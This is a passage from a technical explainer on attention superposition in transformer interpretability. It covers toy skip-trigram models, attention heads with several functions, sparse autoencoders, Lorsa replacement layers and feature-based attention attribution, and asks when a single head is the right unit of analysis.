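In these cases, researchers could still describe what each head contributes. If the attention superposition hypothesis is right, this is not always possible. The hypothesis is that the natural unit of attention is a rule about where to read and what to copy, and that a layer can implement more of these units than it has heads. One unit would then be spread over several heads, and one head would take part in several units.

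The first toy model for this idea learned skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. For example, if 0 appears earlier, the next token is 4 when the current token is 1, and 5 when the current token is 2. A single head can't learn both patterns by attending to 0, because it copies the same information from 0 in both cases. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a model with more such patterns than heads can't give each pattern its own head.

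Anthropic's researchers later worked out how two heads solve this task, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) gives the algorithm. One head attends to the current token and always predicts as if 0 had appeared. The other attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, this head attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. With 5 as an example size, the contributions to the logit of 4 are:

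| | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 appeared earlier | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 did not appear | +5 | −5 | 0 |

On a prompt with 0, direct logit attribution attributes the whole 5 to the first head. Noising with values from a prompt without 0 gives the first head a score of 0 and the second head a score of 5. Both results are correct, because the first head supplies the prediction and the second determines whether it remains, but neither is enough to identify the conditional rule.

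After finding this algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that the example was superposition in the strict sense. Each head has a function that a person can describe, and the pair combines these functions to compute a condition. Trained models divide the patterns between the heads less cleanly than this.

A second toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to the hypothesis. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five "true" units, each with its own attention patterns and weights, and trained a model to reproduce their output with only two heads. The model could choose how strongly each unit entered each head. If m_i is the pair of strengths for unit i, A_i its attention pattern and W_i its value and output weights, the two heads together compute

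```
output = ReLU( sum over i and j of ( m_i · m_j ) A_i W_j x )
```

Here x is the residual stream, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The terms with i = j are the five units. The other terms are interference, in which one unit's attention pattern moves what another unit's weights read. Five vectors can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable. It does little harm if each unit attends to few positions and reads few features, because the wrong combinations then seldom move anything. This fits the experiment, in which superposition tended to appear only when the value and output weights were sparse (mostly zero). The learned strengths formed a pattern much like the one in earlier toy models that store more features than they have dimensions.

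Patching one of these heads would give misleading scores. Suppose the five vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, with the first at (1, 0) and the second at (0.31, 0.95). Setting the first head to zero removes the first unit but leaves the second with 0.95², or 90 per cent, of its strength. A researcher who tested only a task that used the first unit would conclude that the head was dedicated to that unit, although the head also carries parts of others.

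The toy model shows that training can produce this arrangement when two heads must do the work of five units, but not that it does so in language models.

### One head with several functions

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe the converse case, a single head with three unrelated functions. It is in an early layer of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, and earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that measure the width of a line of text. They built a tool that displays where a head attends across a wide range of text, and found these behaviours:

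- From one line break, the head attends to the previous line break, as the earlier work had described.
- The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- The head also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The description of the years is still incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers could not have guessed this limit from the examples.

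A patch between two texts with different line widths would leave the head's other two functions out of the score, so "this head measures line width" would describe its role only on those texts. Zero ablation on ordinary text would disable all three functions at once, so the score would combine their effects.

A head can have several functions without being in superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write line widths along one direction and years along another, and later components can distinguish them without using other heads' outputs. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later components need other neurons' activations to determine which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues do not know whether their head is in superposition.

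Such heads are probably common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the ten learned features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. This figure depends on human judgement about which roles are related. In Haiku 3.5, for example, a head known for choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions was also active in dialogues and sentiment labelling. Luger and colleagues suspect that the head has one function in all these cases, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced.

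### Reading units from a layer's output

A researcher who doubts that heads are the right units can try to learn better ones. Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer, taken before the output matrix. Each head's contribution to a learned feature is one term of a sum:

```
input to feature i = w_i1 · z_1 + w_i2 · z_2 + ... + w_i12 · z_12
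```

Here z_k is the output of head k and w_ik is the part of the feature's weights that applies to that head. In GPT-2 small, only 3 to 21 features were active on average, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76 to 99 per cent of its benefit to the model's predictions.

One of the features signals that the current text is a question and is active on phrases such as "Which pass option". Suppose three heads contributed 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to a feature like this one, and the feature became active above 1.7. The total is 2.4, so the feature is active, but removing any one head would turn it off. This threshold is part of the autoencoder. Unless a later component of the model has a similar threshold, the three heads only supply partial evidence that adds up.

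### Replacing an attention layer with small units

An autoencoder describes what a layer wrote but does not explain where its heads attended. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, tries to cover both. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a new attention layer that takes the same input as the original and has to predict its output. Each new unit collects a single number and writes along a single direction:

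```
activation of unit h at position i:  z_h[i] = sum over j of A_h[i,j] ( v_h · x[j] )
layer output at position i:          sum of z_h[i] o_h over the K units with the largest z_h[i]
```

The vector v_h determines what the unit reads, and o_h is the direction in which it writes. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads, and 64 are active at each token. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads, and 128 are active at each token. Each unit reads and writes in one dimension, but its query and key weights are as large as an original head's, and groups of units share these weights.

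Many of the units have narrow functions. One in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by induction, and others predict last names or abbreviations the same way. In Llama, three units respond to the first number in "36 + 62 =". One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for final digits 4 to 6 and one for final digits 6 to 8. Each unit alone gives only partial evidence about the number, but 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

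To find out how the units relate to the original heads, He and colleagues measured how much of each unit's output came from each head in Pythia-160M. They counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90 per cent:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about half |
| 2 | about a quarter |
| 3 | about an eighth |
| More than 3 | about an eighth |

According to the paper's main text, about 25 per cent of the units are spread over several heads, but the detailed count gives about half.

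Either figure is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because a unit can also be spread over heads that hold copies of it. L5H0 and L5H7 contribute about equally to the "you" unit, and both are induction heads that a researcher can understand separately. But when He and colleagues used path patching to measure general induction behaviour, L5H0 scored 4.00 and L5H7 scored 0.62. One head can therefore matter much more than another for a behaviour overall, even when the two contribute about equally to one narrow part of it.

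Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested the superposition hypothesis more directly in an 18-layer model. Each of their replacement units uses a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning its own. When they restricted every unit to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error, and the units more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. Duplicate heads could explain some of the gap, since a unit tied to one of two similar heads loses the other's contribution.

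Units may also extend across layers. A single autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. If units do extend across layers, patching every head in one layer would miss part of the unit.

Jermyn and colleagues became more confident that superposition exists in real models. Luger and colleagues, a partly overlapping group at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they still suspected it but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any one head but became clear when several heads were viewed together. The statistical results are compatible with this position, because none of them provides such an example.

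### Attribution through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the model's own heads but change what they are asked to explain. The method describes the residual stream as a sum of learned features and follows how a feature at one token affects a feature at another. The share of that influence carried by each head is

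```
share of head h = a_s a_t ( f_t · W_O W_V f_s ) · ( attention from target token to source token )
```

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and f_s and f_t are their directions. The method also splits each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the token it attends to. It therefore shows which heads carried a piece of information and what made them attend to it, neither of which a patching score shows.

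Given a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The heads that carried the name responded partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed that feature from the keys of the most important heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". This required altering 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to the name, a form of self-repair.

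The attribution covers attention scores before the softmax, so it does not directly explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. It also depends on how well the features describe the residual stream. When the researchers tried to trace how the model recognises the right option in a multiple-choice question, the part the features failed to describe obscured the inputs that came from other tokens.

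### Whether a replacement computes the same way

A learned replacement for an attention layer can reproduce the layer's output without computing it the same way. In the IOI sentence, "John" occurs twice. If an original head copies the name from its first occurrence, a replacement unit could copy it from the second, and the outputs would agree on every normal sentence. A researcher who read the replacement's attention pattern would then be wrong about where the original head copies the name from.

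Lorsa is open to this objection because it learns its own query and key weights. In tests by He et al., Lorsa left 12.4 per cent of the output's variance unexplained when the original heads' query and key weights were held fixed, and 11.2 or 11.3 per cent when it learned its own, depending on where training started. They conclude that the learned weights capture information missing from the original ones. But the original layer produces its output with the original weights, so the improvement may come partly from attending in ways the model doesn't.

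Other methods avoid this risk by not explaining why the heads attended where they did. Sparse autoencoders start from the original heads' outputs, and the replacement units of Jermyn and colleagues reuse the original attention patterns.

All three methods also restrict each unit to writing along one direction. A head that continues many kinds of repeated text therefore appears as hundreds of units, such as one for "you" and another for last names. Luger and colleagues suggest that some of these may be better understood as a single behaviour. The number of units and the share that seem to be spread over several heads thus depend partly on the method.

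Several checks go beyond comparing outputs on ordinary text:

- Change one input to both layers, such as the vector at the first "John" but not the second, and see whether their outputs change in the same way.
- Alter the proposed features inside the original model, as Kamath and colleagues did, and see whether attention and the answer change as predicted.
- Test the method where the units are known. *Gated Attention Blocks* did this with toy skip-trigrams and recovered one head for each pattern that the original model had spread over several.
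- Split a real head with known functions. Luger and colleagues propose finding three heads that each perform one function of the line-width head and checking that together they reproduce its output.

The last check would be especially informative, but Luger and colleagues present it as work still to be done.

### When the head is still the right unit

The head seems a better unit than anything smaller for studying where a model reads. Everything a head writes at a token comes through one attention pattern, so its functions can't attend to different places at once. In the Lorsa experiments, He and colleagues could reduce what each unit reads and writes to one dimension, but performance fell sharply when the query and key weights were smaller than an original head's, or when there were fewer independent sets of them than original heads. The drop may reflect a limit of the training method, but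 it suggests that the rule for where to attend does not easily break into smaller pieces.

A head is also a reasonable unit when one description covers most of its behaviour on varied text. L10H7 in GPT-2 small comes close, since copy suppression accounts for most of its direct effect on web text. The answer-selection head in Haiku 3.5 may be another example, and splitting it into single-direction units would hide what those units have in common.

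A head can be the right unit of analysis even if it has other functions elsewhere, as long as the claim names the task. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku statements such as "the color of a banana is yellow". Some heads were active when the stated property matched the object, and others when it did not. Scaling the output of just one of these heads reversed the model's answer. This shows that one head can change the answer on these prompts, but not that the model normally relies on that head alone.

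Single heads are hardest to justify as the unit of analysis when patching each one alone has a small effect but patching them together has a large one. For answer biases in Llama-3.1-8B, a set of eight heads is a workable unit. In Qwen-2.5-14B, 16 heads reverse only 58 per cent of the switches. Nobody has yet shown whether the rest depend on more heads of the same kind, on MLPs, or on units that no list of heads would reveal.
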